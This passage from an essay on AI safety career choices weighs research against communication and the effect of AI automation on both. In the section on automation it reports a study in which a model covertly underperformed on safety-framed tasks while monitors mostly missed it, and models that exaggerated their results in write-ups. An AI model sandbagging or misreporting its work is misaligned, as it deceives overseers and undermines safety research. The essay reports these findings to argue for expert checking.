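The Center deserves some credit for publishing a poor score for its own course. But it warned that most of the inputs were first guesses, and it hadn't been able to check the Atlas Fellowship's inputs with the organisers. The score for undergraduate stipends fell from 18,000 to 340 once the model allowed for delay, changes in productivity and people leaving AI. Switching between two plausible opinions about which research topics matter could change a programme's estimated benefit by a factor of a thousand, an even wider range than in the disputes over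 viewer-minutes.

The model counts only research, so it leaves out the value of persuasion. A communicator's work counts only if a viewer later becomes a researcher. Someone who convinces a minister to require independent tests adds no research years, and neither does an engineer who discovers that a test environment is connected to the internet.

Political success is hard to convert into research years. If a law delayed dangerous AI by a year, about 750 technical researchers would each have another year to work, or 750 research years before any adjustment. A campaign with one chance in 1,000 of winning such a law would be worth 0.75 research years. But nobody knows whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in a million, and the calculation would leave out the value of any law that prevented a disaster without helping researchers. Priya's example has the same gap, because her next employer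 can give her some idea of how well other candidates would do, but nobody has measured v, the value of a unit of communication compared with a unit of research.

### What automation changes

The next candidate for some research posts may soon be an AI system. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) estimates how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that models complete half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and the length has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

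A full-time MATS project of 12 weeks takes about 480 hours. If the trend continued, models would reach that length after

3.6 × log₂(480 / 27) ≈ 15 months

or early in 2028. That calculation probably flatters the models, since a research project rarely has an answer that anyone can check automatically, and success half the time isn't enough for many purposes. But someone who plans to spend two years training for routine experimental work should take the possibility seriously.

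Models have been much worse at inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups exaggerated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but their results are harder to interpret because they already had information about the human method.

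Employers expect a similar division of work. Most technical organisations that MATS interviewed thought that within two years they would put more value on people who create new lines of research, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experiments. They already found that senior engineers used AI tools much better than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code without noticing. The two-year expectation is a prediction, and MATS hadn't formally checked how well the predictions in its 2024 report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, had held up. That report also described a role for "amplifiers", managers and organisers who make other people more productive, and demand for them has grown since.

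Safety research may also benefit less from automation than capabilities research does. OpenAI (November 2026) reports in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities research. The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no gap. OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause of the gap in GPT-6 Astra.

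If this problem persists, AI will speed up capabilities more than safety, and safety teams will need more people who can spot deliberately poor work. Someone who only runs experiments that others designed wouldn't meet that need. OpenAI may fix the problem in its next model, but Epoch AI's exaggerated write-ups are another reason for experts to check what AI researchers produce.

How AI agents affect Priya's choice depends on whether they replace researchers or make them more productive. If agents could do 99% of her work in a research post, she would add only 1 unit there, and communication would be the better choice if a unit of it were worth more than one-fortieth of a unit of research. If agents instead made every researcher five times as productive and didn't help communicators, Priya would produce 500 units and the next candidate 475, so she would add 25. If she were an exceptional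 researcher, twice as good as the next candidate, she would add 250 units, and communication would be the better choice only if a unit of it were worth more than 6.25 units of research. The extra research might make each unit less valuable, but the best researchers would still have a stronger reason to stay in research than they do now.

Communication is also at risk of automation, since AI systems can already out-persuade expert humans. Advocates whose work depends on a lawmaker's personal trust are probably safer than people who write routine articles or scripts, and MATS's interviewees also expected skill with people to become more important. Because so much is changing, a role someone can start soon has an advantage over one that needs years of preparation. Kairos once estimated that its most promising participants needed one to three years to start doing useful work. It now estimates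 five to nine months, partly because more of them are leaving university or well-paid jobs to start.
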